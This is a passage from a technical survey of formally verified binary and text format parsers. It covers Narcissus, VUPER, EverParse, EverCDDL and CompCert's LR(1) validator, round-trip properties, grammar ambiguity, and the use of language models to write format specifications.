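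In the table's last row, the parser has to build its result. Rocq splits m into its fields and uses the collected facts to replace each field with something the parser has read. The step succeeds only if the final expression no longer contains m, since a parser can't use the message it is recovering. Narcissus also searches for a test of whether the facts are consistent, which is how a parser ends up comparing two copies of a value.

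The search is incomplete because this last step relies on heuristics. It can fail because the format is faulty or only because Narcissus lacks a rule, and the user can finish the proof by hand or add a rule with its own proof. New rules can't make a derived parser incorrect, since Rocq checks them too. A second derivation then turns this bit-by-bit parser into a much faster one that reads whole bytes.

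### Checksums

Internet Protocol headers contain a checksum that helps receivers detect damaged packets. The sender adds up the other 16-bit words of the header, adds any carry back in at the low end, and flips all the bits. For the words 1234 and F000, the sum is 10234. Adding the carry back gives 0235, and flipping the bits gives the checksum FDCA. A receiver that adds up all three words in the same way gets FFFF if nothing has changed.

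A checksum depends on the bits both before and after it, so a sequence of independent fields can't describe it. Delaware and colleagues wrote a combinator that takes two formats, one for the fields before the checksum and one for the fields after it. It relates a message to every string that consists of the first part, 16 more bits and the second part, provided that the whole string passes the check. Usually only one choice of the 16 bits works. But if the other words already add up to FFFF, both 0000 and FFFF satisfy the checksum arithmetic, so a relation is suitable even here because it allows both values.

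The parser needs the header's length before it can verify the checksum. IPv4 headers vary in length, and four bits near the start give the length in 32-bit words. The combinator therefore needs an additional small parser that reads just far enough to work out the length, and the search derives that parser too. If the sum is wrong, the parser rejects the packet without reading further. If it is right, the main parser reads all the fields and treats the checksum as 16 unused bits. The rule also requires both parts to have predictable lengths in whole bytes.

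### Narcissus in a real network stack

Delaware and colleagues derived parsers and serializers for Ethernet, ARP, IPv4, TCP and UDP, which cover every layer of a typical internet connection below the application. A format typically took 10 to 20 lines, plus another 10 to 20 lines of declarations. Several of these formats have features that simpler tools cannot handle. TCP and UDP checksums also cover information from the surrounding IP packet. Ethernet has a 16-bit field that holds either a length of up to 1,500 or a protocol code. These two readings conflicted until a 1997 revision of the standard required all codes to be above 1,535.

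The researchers tested the generated code in MirageOS, a collection of OCaml libraries from which developers build small, self-contained network servers. Each format needed 15 to 30 lines of connecting code. They ran the MirageOS website on the modified system and measured how long pages took to load in Firefox, 250 times for each configuration. The verified code increased load times by less than 1% on small pages and by 0.5 to 4% on large ones, such as a blog page with 4.2 MB of data in 1,040 TCP segments. Part of the increase comes from checks that the original code did not make.

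The MirageOS test suite found no errors in the generated code, but the researchers had to adjust or disable some tests. One test expected packets with wrong checksums to parse, and the new parsers reject them. So a parser can fail existing tests because it follows its specification. Whether it should verify checksums is a decision about the format. Delaware and colleagues acknowledge that some developers skip the check for speed, and Narcissus can also derive more lenient parsers. The researchers still advise strictness for the parser as a whole, since a lenient definition would permit a mail server's parser to turn a malformed packet into the contents of another user's inbox.

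The guarantees also depend on unproved code, including the OCaml data structures for byte strings and some of the rewriting rules that produce whole-byte code.

### Protocol Buffers and unknown fields

Ye and Delaware adopted the same notion of a correct parser for Protocol Buffers. They split the format into two relations. The first links a message to every permitted list of field numbers and values, and the second turns each list into bytes in exactly one way. Only the first relation allows a choice of encoding. It treats a list as a series of updates to a message that starts with default values, and it has a rule for each kind of choice. For instance, writing a field again replaces its value, and a field with an unknown number changes nothing. Ye and Delaware proved their serializer and parser correct for every well-formed message description, and used the official conformance tests to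 check that they had understood the informal standard.

Ye and Delaware's parser drops unknown fields, while Protobuf's own libraries keep them. If a program uses their parser to read a message, changes one field and sends the message on, the next program will not receive any field from a newer version that the parser dropped. The theorems still hold because Ye and Delaware's model does not include unknown fields in the value.

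Keeping the unknown fields saves the data, but it doesn't give the message a canonical encoding. Nested messages and plain byte strings are encoded the same way, so a program without the field's definition can't determine whether it may reorder the contents or must leave them alone. Protobuf's documentation therefore advises against hashing serialized messages to compare them. Blockchain developers have to hash and sign messages, so Cosmos' *ADR 027* (2020) proposes a deterministic encoding for signed messages.

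### VUPER's two levels of strictness

UPER, the bit-packed ASN.1 encoding for mobile networks, falls between these cases. Within one version of a protocol, each value is meant to have a single encoding, apart from a few rare constructs. But the protocols change, and old phones must handle messages from new base stations. The definitions for 5G control messages contain more than 500 extension markers, which show where later versions may add fields.

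Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a message from T-Mobile's network that configures how a phone receives data. It sets two fields: `nrofHARQ`, which concerns retransmissions, has the value n16, and `maxMIMO-Layers`, the number of parallel data streams, is 2. The second field doesn't exist in Release 15 of the standard. Under Release 16 the message takes 33 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
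| 1 | the message contains extensions |
| 0010 | of the four original optional fields, only the third is present |
| 101 | `nrofHARQ` is n16, the last of six options |
| 0000001 | the definition has two groups of extensions (counting from 0000000 for one) |
| 10 | only the first group is present |
| 00000001 | the contents of the group take one byte |
| 10 | of the two fields in the group, only the first is present |
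| 001 | `maxMIMO-Layers` is 2, where 000 would be 1 |
| 000 | padding to a full byte |

A Release 15 parser decodes the first three rows. From the next three, it determines that one group follows and takes one byte, so it skips that byte. The result contains only `nrofHARQ`. If the phone serializes this value, it gets 0 0010 101, which is 8 bits instead of the original 33. The byte round trip fails even though the parser did what the standard requires.

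VUPER's parser therefore also returns a flag that shows whether the number of extensions was the one it expected. Leaving out buffers and positions, Zhou and colleagues prove three main properties:

```
surjection:        if s writes b for v, then p(b) = (v, same version)
strong injection:  if p(b) = (v, same version), then s writes b for v
weak injection:    if p(b) = (v, either flag), then s succeeds on v
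```

Both full round trips hold for messages of the parser's own version. For all other messages, only weak injection holds, which has the same content as Theorem 2.4 of Narcissus. It ensures that the parser returns only values that satisfy the constraints of the standard. For example, UPER writes a number from 1 to 6 in three bits, which have eight patterns. A parser that does not check the range returns 7 or 8 for the last two patterns. This violates weak injection because the serializer rejects those values.

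By itself, however, weak injection does little to ensure that the parser returns the right value. Imagine a Release 15 parser that returned `nrofHARQ` = n2 for every message with unknown extensions, whatever the message contained. The value is valid and the serializer accepts it, so weak injection holds. The other two properties don't apply, because they cover only messages with the same-version flag. A parser could therefore misread every message from a newer network and still satisfy all of VUPER's stated properties. In Narcissus, the same theorem is only a by-product, and the definition of a correct parser supplies the missing requirement. Ye and Delaware's rule that an unknown field changes nothing would rule out the imaginary parser. For UPER, one could require that an old parser, given the output of a newer serializer, return the original value without its new fields.

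VUPER's actual parser doesn't behave like the imaginary one, as far as tests can show. Zhou and colleagues generated 28,816 Release 17 messages with extensions and gave them to parsers for Releases 16 and 17. The Release 16 parser accepted 26,864 messages and flagged every one it accepted. The Release 17 parser rejected 1,623 of these because the malformed part was inside an extension that the Release 16 parser had skipped. In a test of 667,825 inputs, the Release 17 parser accepted every message that the Release 16 parser had accepted. It flagged about 21,000 of those accepted messages, so strong injection doesn't cover those either. The researchers had first removed seven message types that Release 17 redefined without using the extension mechanism.

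These properties are harder to prove than they look. An old parser whose version has two groups of extensions may read a message with five. The message shows that five can be encoded, but not that two can, so the researchers needed an extra lemma that every permitted count has an encoding. The serializer also has to write the length of each group before it has encoded the contents. VUPER calculates this length with a separate function and includes a proof that the function agrees with the serializer. It supports contents of up to 16 kilobytes, and weak injection holds only within that limit. The framework, including its compiler, has about 12,000 lines of Rocq and took an estimated four to five person-months.

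### The dispute over strictness

Researchers disagree about what a verified parser should guarantee. Ramananandro and colleagues write that Narcissus "only proves the correctness of its parsers", whereas EverParse also proves them secure (non-malleable), meaning that each value has exactly one encoding. The criticism is accurate about what Narcissus checks. A correct Narcissus parser is non-malleable if the format allows only one encoding per value, but Narcissus doesn't check whether it does. An engineer who leaves a reserved byte in a message that another program will hash gets a complete proof and no warning, even though the ignored byte can allow attacks like those on Bitcoin. EverParse would reject a parser that ignores the byte.

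Yet the 2019 version of EverParse could not support Protocol Buffers in general, and proving a parser non-malleable would not help Protocol Buffers users if it rejected valid messages. Ramananandro and colleagues don't claim that every format should be non-malleable. They consider it straightforward to make the property depend on a flag in each parser's metadata, so that the library could also cover malleable formats.

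Zhou and colleagues argue that a strict one-to-one matching can't accommodate extensions, and that a fully malleable format in the style of Narcissus isn't appropriate because UPER is fundamentally not a malleable encoding. The second point doesn't rule out using a relation in principle, since a relation can allow only one encoding per value. The first holds only if the parser discards unknown extensions. EverParse's description of TLS leaves the list of extension types open and keeps the data of an unknown extension as raw bytes, so old programs can read new messages and still reproduce them exactly. Zhou and colleagues considered adding unknown extensions to the values in UPER too, but thought this would undermine the encoding model, because a serializer should write only fields that its own version defines. That rule is reasonable for a phone, which doesn't need to forward such messages,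 but a program that does would be better off with EverParse's solution.

VUPER's strictness also makes it reject messages that real equipment sends. UPER forbids senders to write out a simple field that has its default value, but one mobile operator's equipment does so anyway. VUPER rejected 3,906 of 18,499 recorded 5G messages from that network, about 21%, for this reason. Every other parser in the comparison accepted them all. VUPER follows the standard, but a phone that used it would lose the rejected messages.

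VUPER is stricter about padding than the standard, requiring the unused bits at the end of an extension group, such as the last three in the example above, to be zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the standard doesn't explicitly require this and count the resulting rejections as false alarms. Strong injection effectively requires the stricter rule, because a parser that ignored these bits would accept several encodings of one value. The problem is the same as with Narcissus's unused byte, and a relation could have allowed any padding while staying strict about everything else.

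Zhou and colleagues reported that the open-source tool asn1c accepts non-canonical encodings. Its maintainers initially responded by citing the robustness principle, an internet maxim that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. They later added an option that makes the parser reject the reported encodings, but left it off by default.

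## Can a tool tell from the grammar alone whether a format is unambiguous?

If a format gives one byte string two values, no correct parser for it exists, so a grader should check the format description for ambiguity before looking at any code. A tool can do this check automatically for some binary schema languages. Most text formats are described by context-free grammars, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous, but a tool can guarantee unambiguity for restricted classes of these grammars.

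### Schemas for CBOR

CBOR determines how to write numbers, strings, arrays and maps in binary, but not which of these a message should contain. Protocol designers specify that in CDDL (Concise Data Definition Language), a schema language that the IETF proposed in 2019. Ramananandro and colleagues give this example, which describes an organisation's name, status and salaries:

```
[ tstr, ("company" / "nonprofit"), { ? ("CEO": tstr), * (tstr => uint) } ]
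```

Square brackets stand for an array and curly brackets for a map. `tstr` is a text string, `uint` a non-negative integer, `/` separates alternatives, `?` marks an optional part, and `*` allows any number of repetitions. In JSON notation, one matching record is

```
[ "ACME Corp.", "company", { "J.D.": 1842, "M.S.": 1729, "CEO": "J.D." } ]
```

Ramananandro and colleagues wrote the first formal semantics of CDDL and a tool, EverCDDL, that checks schemas and generates verified parsers and serializers from them. In their semantics, the value of a choice records which alternative matched. This makes the schema `uint / any` ambiguous, because the number 42 matches both alternatives. A program can build the value "second alternative, 42", but the parser tries the alternatives in order and returns "first alternative, 42", so the value round trip fails.

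Maps are another source of ambiguity because their entries have no fixed order. If a map has the keys 18 and 42, both with text values, the pattern `uint => tstr` could match either entry. The repeated pattern `* (uint => tstr)` matches every such entry, so there is no choice to make.

EverCDDL therefore accepts a schema only if it meets four conditions, slightly simplified here:

- Each pattern in a map either names a fixed key or takes all matching entries.
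- No CBOR item matches two alternatives of the same choice.
- In an array, a repeated pattern never matches an element that the next pattern could match.
- Neighbouring patterns in a map never claim the same entry.

Without the colon after `"CEO"`, the salary schema would violate the last condition, because "CEO" is also a text string and could be a key in the salary table. The colon means that if the key is present, its value must be a text string, or the whole map is invalid. EverCDDL can therefore rewrite the table to cover all text keys except "CEO", and the schema passes. Ramananandro and colleagues proved that such rewriting never changes which CBOR items are valid.

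For every schema that EverCDDL accepts, the theorems guarantee that the parser never returns the same value for two different CBOR items, and that the value round trip holds for all "serializable" values. A salary table with the same key twice, for example, is not serializable. This restriction can't hide a parser's failures, because the theorems also guarantee that every value the parser returns is serializable.

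A rejection doesn't prove that a schema is ambiguous. For instance, EverCDDL rejects `[* uint, uint]`, which is unambiguous. The repetition consumes every number without backtracking, so nothing remains for the last `uint` and no array matches. The rejection is still useful, because a parser for this schema would satisfy many properties by accepting nothing. EverCDDL also rejects recursive schemas, since an attacker could use deep nesting to exhaust the stack.

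### COSE and secure boot

Ramananandro and colleagues tried EverCDDL on COSE, the standard for signing CBOR data. The standard defines its messages in prose and adds a CDDL schema as an illustration. The researchers found two differences between the prose and the schema. The prose forbids header keys 5 and 6 from appearing together, but the schema allowed it. The schema also relied on the parser skipping an optional array element if taking it made the rest of the array fail, but CDDL doesn't allow this. Given an array with one byte string, a parser for `[? bstr, bstr]` matches the string to the optional element and then fails because the required one is missing.

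The researchers corrected both mistakes. Checking the schema alone could not have revealed the first one, because a schema that permits both keys can still be unambiguous.

F* verified the generated COSE code in five minutes on one processor core. The researchers then wrote a signature checker and proved that any payload it returns has a valid signature under the given key. Their parser accepts only CBOR's deterministic encoding, so it rejects some messages that the COSE standard allows.

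The other case study is the DICE Protection Environment, a protocol that lets a device prove which software it started with. The researchers generated code for six message types and added it to an existing verified implementation, with proofs that connect the bytes of a request to the bytes of the reply.

### Why no algorithm can check every grammar

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules, each of which lets a symbol stand for a sequence of other symbols and characters. Here is one for subtraction:

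```
expr = expr "-" expr | number
```

No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous, though some ambiguities are easy to spot. For example, a grammar that lets subtraction group either way gives the text 8-3-2 two derivations, one for (8-3)-2, which is 3, and one for 8-(3-2), which is 7.

The usual proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post proved unsolvable by any algorithm in 1946. The puzzle consists of a numbered list of word pairs, such as

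| Number | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

The question is whether some sequence of numbers spells the same text with the first words as with the second words. Here the sequence 1, 2 does, because a + ba and ab + a are both aba. Any such puzzle can become a grammar:

```
start  = first | second
first  = "a" first "1"   | "ba" first "2" | "a" "1"  | "ba" "2"
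second = "ab" second "1" | "a" second "2" | "ab" "1" | "a" "2"
```

The digits at the end of a text show which pairs it used, so neither `first` nor `second` is ambiguous by itself. The whole grammar is ambiguous only if both can produce the same text, which happens exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The text for this solution is aba21. An algorithm that could detect ambiguity in every grammar could therefore also determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

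A program can still find an ambiguity, if there is one, by trying all texts in order of length. The search never ends on an unambiguous grammar, so it can't confirm that a grammar is unambiguous.

### LR(1) grammars

Parser generators avoid this problem by accepting only some grammars. An LR(1) parser reads from left to right, keeps a stack of the pieces it has recognised, and looks one symbol ahead. At each step it either pushes the next symbol onto the stack or combines the top pieces using a grammar rule. A grammar is LR(1) if the stack and the next symbol always determine which step to take, so each valid text has only one derivation.

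The subtraction grammar fails this test. After 8-3, with another minus sign ahead, the parser could combine 8-3 or continue reading. The following version is LR(1) and always groups to the left, unless the text has parentheses:

```
expr = expr "-" term | term
term = number | "(" expr ")"
```

Some unambiguous grammars also cause conflicts in an LR(1) parser generator, so a conflict report doesn't prove ambiguity. The grammar `pal = "a" pal "a" | "b" pal "b" | ""` gives every even-length palindrome of a's and b's exactly one derivation, but an LR(1) parser can't determine when it has reached the middle.

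A grader has to check the particular grammar it was given, because a language that has an unambiguous grammar can also have ambiguous ones. The first subtraction grammar is ambiguous, even though it describes a very simple language, numbers with minus signs between them. *CBCL* notes that every deterministic context-free language (any language with an LR(1) grammar) has an unambiguous grammar, but this doesn't support its conclusion that unambiguity needs no separate proof for each grammar.

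### A verified check of the grammar

Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy (2012), in *Validating LR(1) Parsers*, made this check trustworthy for CompCert, the verified C compiler. CompCert needed it because the parser in an early version had no proof, and when researchers searched C compilers for bugs, the parser was the only part of that version where they found any (Schaefer, Varner and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus*).

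Jourdan and colleagues don't trust the parser generator, Menhir. For each grammar, Menhir produces a table of parser steps and a certificate that lists, for every state of the parser, which rules it may be in the middle of. A validator, written and proved correct in Rocq, checks that the table contains every step these rules require. If the check succeeds, three theorems apply:

- Soundness: if the parser accepts a text and returns v, the grammar derives that text with value v.
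- Safety: the parser never runs into an internal error, such as taking a piece from an empty stack.
- Completeness: if the grammar derives a text with value v, the parser returns v, provided it may run for enough steps.

Completeness and safety imply that the grammar is unambiguous. Suppose the grammar derives one text with the values v and w. The parser then returns both v and w on this text, but a parser is a function, so v = w. The validator ignores how the rules compute their values, so the argument also applies when the values are entire derivation trees. The grammar therefore has at most one derivation for each text.

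The C grammar has 263 rules and its parser 505 states, and validation took 19 seconds. The verified parser ran about five times slower than the old one and made compilation about 20% slower overall. One reason is that CompCert now parses every program twice, because the published C grammar is ambiguous in three ways:

1. In `if (x) if (y) s; else t;`, the `else` could belong to either `if`. According to *In which I have Opinions about parsing and grammars*, the C standard settles this in prose next to the grammar, so anyone who gives only the rules to a generator has to find out how it resolves the conflict.
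2. `a * b;` declares a pointer if `a` is the name of a type, and otherwise multiplies two numbers.
3. In `int f(int (a));`, where `a` is the name of a type, `a` could be the name of a parameter or part of the parameter's type.

Jourdan and colleagues removed the first ambiguity by rewriting the grammar. To resolve the other two, they first run an unverified parser that labels each name as a type or a variable. The theorems cover the labelled symbols but not the labelling, so a wrong label could still change the meaning of a C program.

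### Newer verified text parsers

Menhir is still being actively developed, and the *Menhir Reference Manual* (Pottier and Régis-Gianas, 2026) documents a version from February 2026. Other researchers have since verified parsers for different classes of grammars. Ramananandro and colleagues list a generator for LL(1) grammars, which are more restrictive than LR(1), and a parser based on the more flexible ALL(*) algorithm, both in Rocq.

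Schaefer and colleagues object that each of these projects handles one class of grammars and builds its proofs anew. Their alternative, Dependent Lambek Calculus, is a language for writing many kinds of verified parsers, with a prototype in the proof assistant Agda. Its types are grammars, and its type checker rejects any parser that skips, repeats or reorders input characters, so any tree returned by a parser that type-checks is a valid derivation of the input. To show that the parser never rejects valid text, the programmer must also describe the rejected texts and prove that they don't overlap with the accepted ones.

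A parser can meet these guarantees even if its grammar is ambiguous, since it could return one valid tree when there are two. A grader would need a separate proof of unambiguity. The basic definitions for such proofs are widely available. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists formalizations of context-free grammars in five proof assistants and adds a more general kind of grammar in Lean.

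### Ordered choice

A parsing expression grammar (PEG) looks like a context-free grammar but describes a procedure. The choice `e1 / e2` tries `e1` first and tries `e2` only if `e1` fails. Because of this fixed order, no text can have two results, so every PEG is unambiguous. A parser that remembers intermediate results can parse text with any PEG in linear time. Python's main implementation switched to a PEG-based parser in version 3.9.

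Ordered choice works well for the dangling `else`. If the rule tries `if` with `else` before `if` without it, the `else` attaches to the nearest `if`, as the C standard requires.

But ordered choice can hide a fault in the format. A PEG for the ambiguous card-suit codes that tries the longer codes first is unambiguous but still turns hearts and spades into clubs and diamonds. The rule `"1" / "10"` would be worse, since its second alternative can never match. In both cases the value round trip fails, as it did with `uint / any`. A PEG's guaranteed unambiguity therefore doesn't help a grader until somebody proves the value round trip too.

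A grader also cannot translate every context-free grammar into a PEG, because some context-free languages have no PEG. Kim and Park (2026) proved this in *Separating Parsing Expression Grammars using Cell-Probe Lower Bounds*, settling a question that had been open for years. They showed that a PEG for one specially built language would yield a data structure faster than a known lower bound permits, and they formalized the argument in Lean. Every language with an LR(1) grammar does have a PEG.

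### Why text loses the byte round trip

An unambiguous text format can satisfy the value round trip, but it rarely satisfies the byte round trip. In JSON, a program might receive this sensor reading:

```
{ "payload": [0, 2.15e2], "kind": "\u0074emperature" }
```

A parser that ignores the order of fields returns the temperature reading with payload 0, 215. A typical serializer then writes

```
{"kind":"temperature","payload":[0,215]}
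```

Parsing this again gives the same reading, but the spaces, the field order and two spellings have changed. In formats that allow comments, the round trip usually loses them too.

In arithmetic, the same happens with redundant parentheses. Using the LR(1) grammar above, let a value be a tree whose leaves are numbers and whose other nodes are subtractions. A correct serializer is

```
print(n)     = the digits of n
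print(x - y) = print(x) "-" print(y)        if y is a number
               print(x) "-(" print(y) ")"   if y is a subtraction
```

The texts 8-3-2 and ((8-3))-2 have the same tree, and `print` returns 8-3-2 for both. For the tree of 8-(3-2), `print` includes the parentheses. Without them, the parser would return the tree for (8-3)-2, and the value round trip would fail.

To prove the value round trip, it is enough to show that, for every tree v, the grammar derives `print(v)` with value v. This follows by induction, since `print` always writes the left side as an `expr` and the right side as a `term`. The completeness theorem of Jourdan and colleagues then implies that the parser returns v, so the proof doesn't require reasoning about the parser's states.

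### Three repairs

The strictest repair is to choose one canonical text for each value and reject all others. Any parser p and serializer s that satisfy the value round trip can be made strict with a small wrapper:

```
p'(b) = p(b) if s(p(b)) = b, and otherwise an error
```

The byte round trip now holds by definition. The value round trip still holds, because p(s(v)) = v means that s(v) passes the extra check. The check suits signed messages but is impractical for configuration files that people write by hand.

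A more lenient repair is to compare the serializer's output with a normalized version of the original text. The grader writes a function N that removes optional spaces, sorts fields and standardizes spellings, and requires s(p(b)) = N(b) for every valid text b. The grader has to base N on the format description, not on the submitted code, because defining N(b) as s(p(b)) would make the requirement hold automatically.

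Programmers often use a simpler test, in which they parse a text, print the value, parse the result, and compare the two values. If the parser returns only valid values, the value round trip already guarantees that this test passes, because setting v = p(b) in p(s(v)) = v gives p(s(p(b))) = p(b). A JSON parser could therefore return an empty payload for every text with a space after a colon and still pass, as long as the serializer never writes such a space. Comparing with N would reveal the error, because N keeps the payload.

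The third option is to keep every character in the parsed value. This restores the byte round trip, which matters for editors and for programs that change one line of a configuration file. In *JSON parser preserving formatting/whitespace in round trip (streaming, no_std)*, a discussion on a Rust forum, one programmer needed even 2 and 2.0 to remain distinct. The developer of the bufjson library replied that it keeps the original text of all numbers and whitespace. A JSON library for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, returns a tree of the source symbols for the same purpose.

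With this approach, two texts that differ by one space parse to different values. Programs that need only the data must add a second step that discards the spelling. The pkg.go.dev documentation for Go's `jsontext` package makes a similar division, reserving "decode" for processing the grammar and "unmarshal" for turning the result into Go values. A grader has to check both steps, because a "parser" and "serializer" that each return their input unchanged will round-trip perfectly without parsing anything.

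### HTTP in front of EverParse

Different spellings of the same web address have caused serious security bugs. A server may treat `/api/policy` and `/api/./policy` as the same address, while the access check in front of it treats them as different. In a 2025 vulnerability in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two layers of software normalized addresses differently, which let attackers bypass the login.

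Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, avoid normalization. They use EverParse to decide whether a request is allowed, but HTTP is a text protocol and EverParse's notation describes binary formats. They therefore wrote an extractor, in 1,264 lines of verified F* code, that turns each request into fixed binary fields. The extractor compares the request's address byte by byte with a list of known addresses and replaces a match with a four-byte number. A request for any other address gets a "not found" error.

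Other code writes the address number, the method, the user's role and permissions, and up to eight access rules into a 75-byte buffer. The EverParse validator accepts the buffer exactly when one of the rules allows the request and the user hasn't exceeded a rate limit.

Treating each spelling as a separate value is safe here because unknown spellings are rejected and the application receives the address number instead of the original text. It was dangerous in Bitcoin, where the parser accepted both encodings of a signature script. However, an administrator who wants two spellings to work has to list both. Wildcards aren't available, so the OPNsense firewall's 201 address patterns become 420 separate addresses. Iammongkol and colleagues verified a configuration large enough for all 420, but their deployed system uses only eight rules.

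Round-trip properties can't be used to check this extractor, because it has no serializer and deliberately discards most of the request. Its correctness depends on a specification of part of the HTTP grammar. The code that copies the fields into the buffer is unproven, and if it used a wrong position, the verified validator would check the wrong bytes. Iammongkol and colleagues rely on inspection and tests for this code.

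### CBCL's S-expressions

*CBCL* uses a much simpler text format. Its messages are S-expressions, nested lists in parentheses such as `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. The grammar is LL(1), so it is unambiguous.

Agents can add message types while running, which could make the language ambiguous again. *CBCL* prevents this by requiring each message in an extension to start with `lang` and the extension's unique name, so the parser can choose the right rules before it reads the rest of the message. A Lean proof shows that the language stays deterministic after any such extension. The unique names serve the same purpose as EverCDDL's requirement that alternatives never overlap.

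The Lean development in *CBCL* contains 176 theorems, including soundness and completeness for the message parser. These two theorems apply to S-expressions that are already trees, and establish which trees are valid messages. The step from characters to trees has weaker guarantees. *CBCL* proves that this step terminates. It also proves that every S-expression is well formed, but because this is true of all trees, it doesn't show that the parser returned the right one. The round-trip theorem for safe symbols and the ten concrete round trips show that only for some inputs.

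For signatures, *CBCL* uses the canonical form of S-expressions from an internet standard, which removes optional spaces and writes a length before each string. The list `(tell bob)` becomes `(4:tell3:bob)`. The Lean theorems don't cover the Rust code that does this. The developer tests the Rust parser against a program extracted from the Lean proofs, but agreement between two parsers doesn't show whether the canonical serializer is injective. This is worth checking because the standard's S-expressions contain only byte strings and lists, whereas *CBCL* distinguishes the number 42 from the string "42". Unless the serializer marks the difference, both become `2:42`, and a signature on a message containing one would also be valid for the same message containing the other.

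## Who writes the grammar, and how is it checked against the standard?

A proof shows that a parser matches its format description, so if the description is wrong, the verified parser is wrong too. Few standards come with a description that a tool can use directly. The TCP standard, for example, defines its header in English prose and block diagrams, which somebody has to translate into a formal notation. The TLS standard has formal declarations, but even these have to be fixed before a tool can use them.

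### Extracting TLS from its standards

Ramananandro and colleagues wrote a program to extract the type declarations from the standards for TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3 and TLS extensions, and from the official registry of numbers for cipher suites, extensions and so on. They then merged and repaired the results by hand. Some repairs were trivial, such as resolving name clashes, but others required a close reading of the standards' prose.

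The declarations don't mark which enumerations later versions may extend. The researchers had to infer this from the prose, which explains how a receiver should react to an unknown number. A receiver has to ignore an unknown extension, but an unknown type of handshake message is an error, so they marked the enumeration of extensions as open and left the enumeration of handshake message types closed.

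TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 also use the same tag for the `Certificate` message but define the message differently. The researchers split the handshake format into one type for each version, plus a third for the opening messages, which arrive before the two sides agree on a version.

In TLS 1.3, each entry in the Certificate message contains either a certificate or a bare public key, with no tag to show which, because the two sides have already agreed on the type. TLS 1.2 has similar untagged unions, one of which made the cross-protocol attack possible. The researchers added an annotation that makes the generated parser take the missing tag as an extra argument. Such a union must be inside a field with an explicit length, so that the outer parser can skip it until the application supplies the tag. The security guarantee holds only if the application supplies the right tag.

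Some length rules appear only in the prose, so the researchers added them to the declarations. The rules for which extensions may appear in which messages are also given in prose and tables, so the researchers wrote a separate extension type for each message.

Standards writers can also misread the notation. One TLS extension carries a ticket for resuming an earlier session, and its contents have one length inside another. A later standard treated the second length as redundant and proposed merging the two to make the format less ambiguous. Ramananandro and colleagues point out that this made the format more ambiguous, because a receiver could no longer distinguish an empty ticket from no ticket.

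### When a wrong description is a security problem

EverParse proves the round-trip properties and non-malleability for whatever format the description defines, even if that format doesn't match the standard. Ramananandro and colleagues call descriptions trusted "for liveness, but not for security", and expect a wrong description to cause incompatible messages at worst. If a description makes a field one byte too short, messages from correct programs will usually fail to parse, and somebody will notice.

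This is most convincing for an application like miTLS, which has its own proofs in F*. If the description omits a length limit, the application's proofs can't rely on that limit.

An ordinary C program has no such protection. Suppose a message contains an offset that points to a table later in the message, and the description omits the rule that the table must lie within the message. The validator then accepts any offset, and C code that relies on the validator may read outside the buffer. Interoperability tests won't reveal the mistake, because correct programs never send an offset that points outside the message.

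A mistake can also change a message's meaning without making it invalid, as with the swapped sensor kinds. And if two programs use different descriptions of one format, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference, as with ZIP files. So a wrong description is harmless only if it causes visible failures, or if the application is safe for every value the description permits.

### 3D and Hyper-V

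Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, adapted EverParse for large C programs that have no proofs of their own. Their description language, 3D (for "Dependent Data Descriptions"), resembles C's type declarations. The sensor format would look like this:

```
typedef struct _READING {
    UINT8 kind { kind == 1 || kind == 2 };
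    UINT8 length;
    UINT8 payload[:byte-size length];
} READING;
```

The braces after a field contain a condition on its value. The tool turns this description into a C function that checks whether a buffer contains a valid reading. Enumerations in 3D take four bytes by default, whereas TLS's notation uses as few bytes as possible. Someone who copied the TLS declaration of `Kind` into 3D without changing the size would describe a different format.

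Microsoft uses 3D in Hyper-V, its virtualization software. Virtual Switch, a component of the Windows kernel, passes network packets between virtual machines and the network card, and it has to be secure even though a virtual machine may be hostile. The virtual machine can change some packets in memory while the kernel is checking them. The generated code therefore comes with a proof that it never reads the same byte twice, so an attacker can't supply one value during the check and another afterwards.

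The description covers four layers of messages with 137 structures, 22 case types (unions whose layout depends on a tag) and 30 enumerations. From its 5,026 lines, the tool generated about 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds. Writing the description took far longer, because some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years. In a 2025 talk, *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, Ramananandro puts the effort at about one person-year, spent on reading documents and code, writing tests, and tightening the rules without breaking existing systems. Swamy and colleagues report that they had been maintaining the code in Windows for 18 months, a figure that later work sometimes gives for the effort instead.

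Some of this work involved choosing format rules that could not be derived from the old definition. For example, one structure originally allowed padding before its payload. The team decided that padding was wasteful in a message that had to be fast, so the description requires the payload to start at byte 12.

One message was too intricate for simple conditions because it contains two arrays, and each element of the first gives the number of elements in the second that belong to it. The description checks these counts with small pieces of code that keep running totals. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that such code makes it harder to judge whether the description is right.

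The new parsers met the requirement to slow the system by no more than 2%. Fuzzing found no bugs in them. Several fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their inputs before they reached the rest of the code. The team began using the descriptions to generate valid test messages instead. When the engineers later reorganized a large part of the description, they proved in F* that the old and new versions had the same meaning.

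### Language models as authors in 2026

Language models can now do some of this writing. When they work from an existing standard, they have to extract the rules first. *AFL-ICP* (2026) describes a fuzzer for industrial control protocols that uses language models to do this. It converts PDF standards to text, keeps long message tables in one piece, and selects chapters by keywords such as "frame" and "format". The fuzzer is meant to simulate a valid client, which only needs the rules for building correct messages. A grader also needs every rule for rejecting incorrect ones, and such a rule may be in a chapter without any of the keywords.

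*RFCLLM* (2026) warns that many tools assume models understand internet standards perfectly. It tests whether models understand the order of a protocol's messages, but not the messages' formats.

It is easier for a model to write a specification from code than from requirements. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compares the two on 500 correct C functions. Three models wrote a specification for each function, and the verification tool Frama-C tried to prove that the code satisfied it:

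| What the models saw | Specifications proved |
|---|---|
| code only | 341 of 1,500 (22.7%) |
| requirement and code | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) |
| requirement and function signature | 139 of 1,500 (9.3%) |

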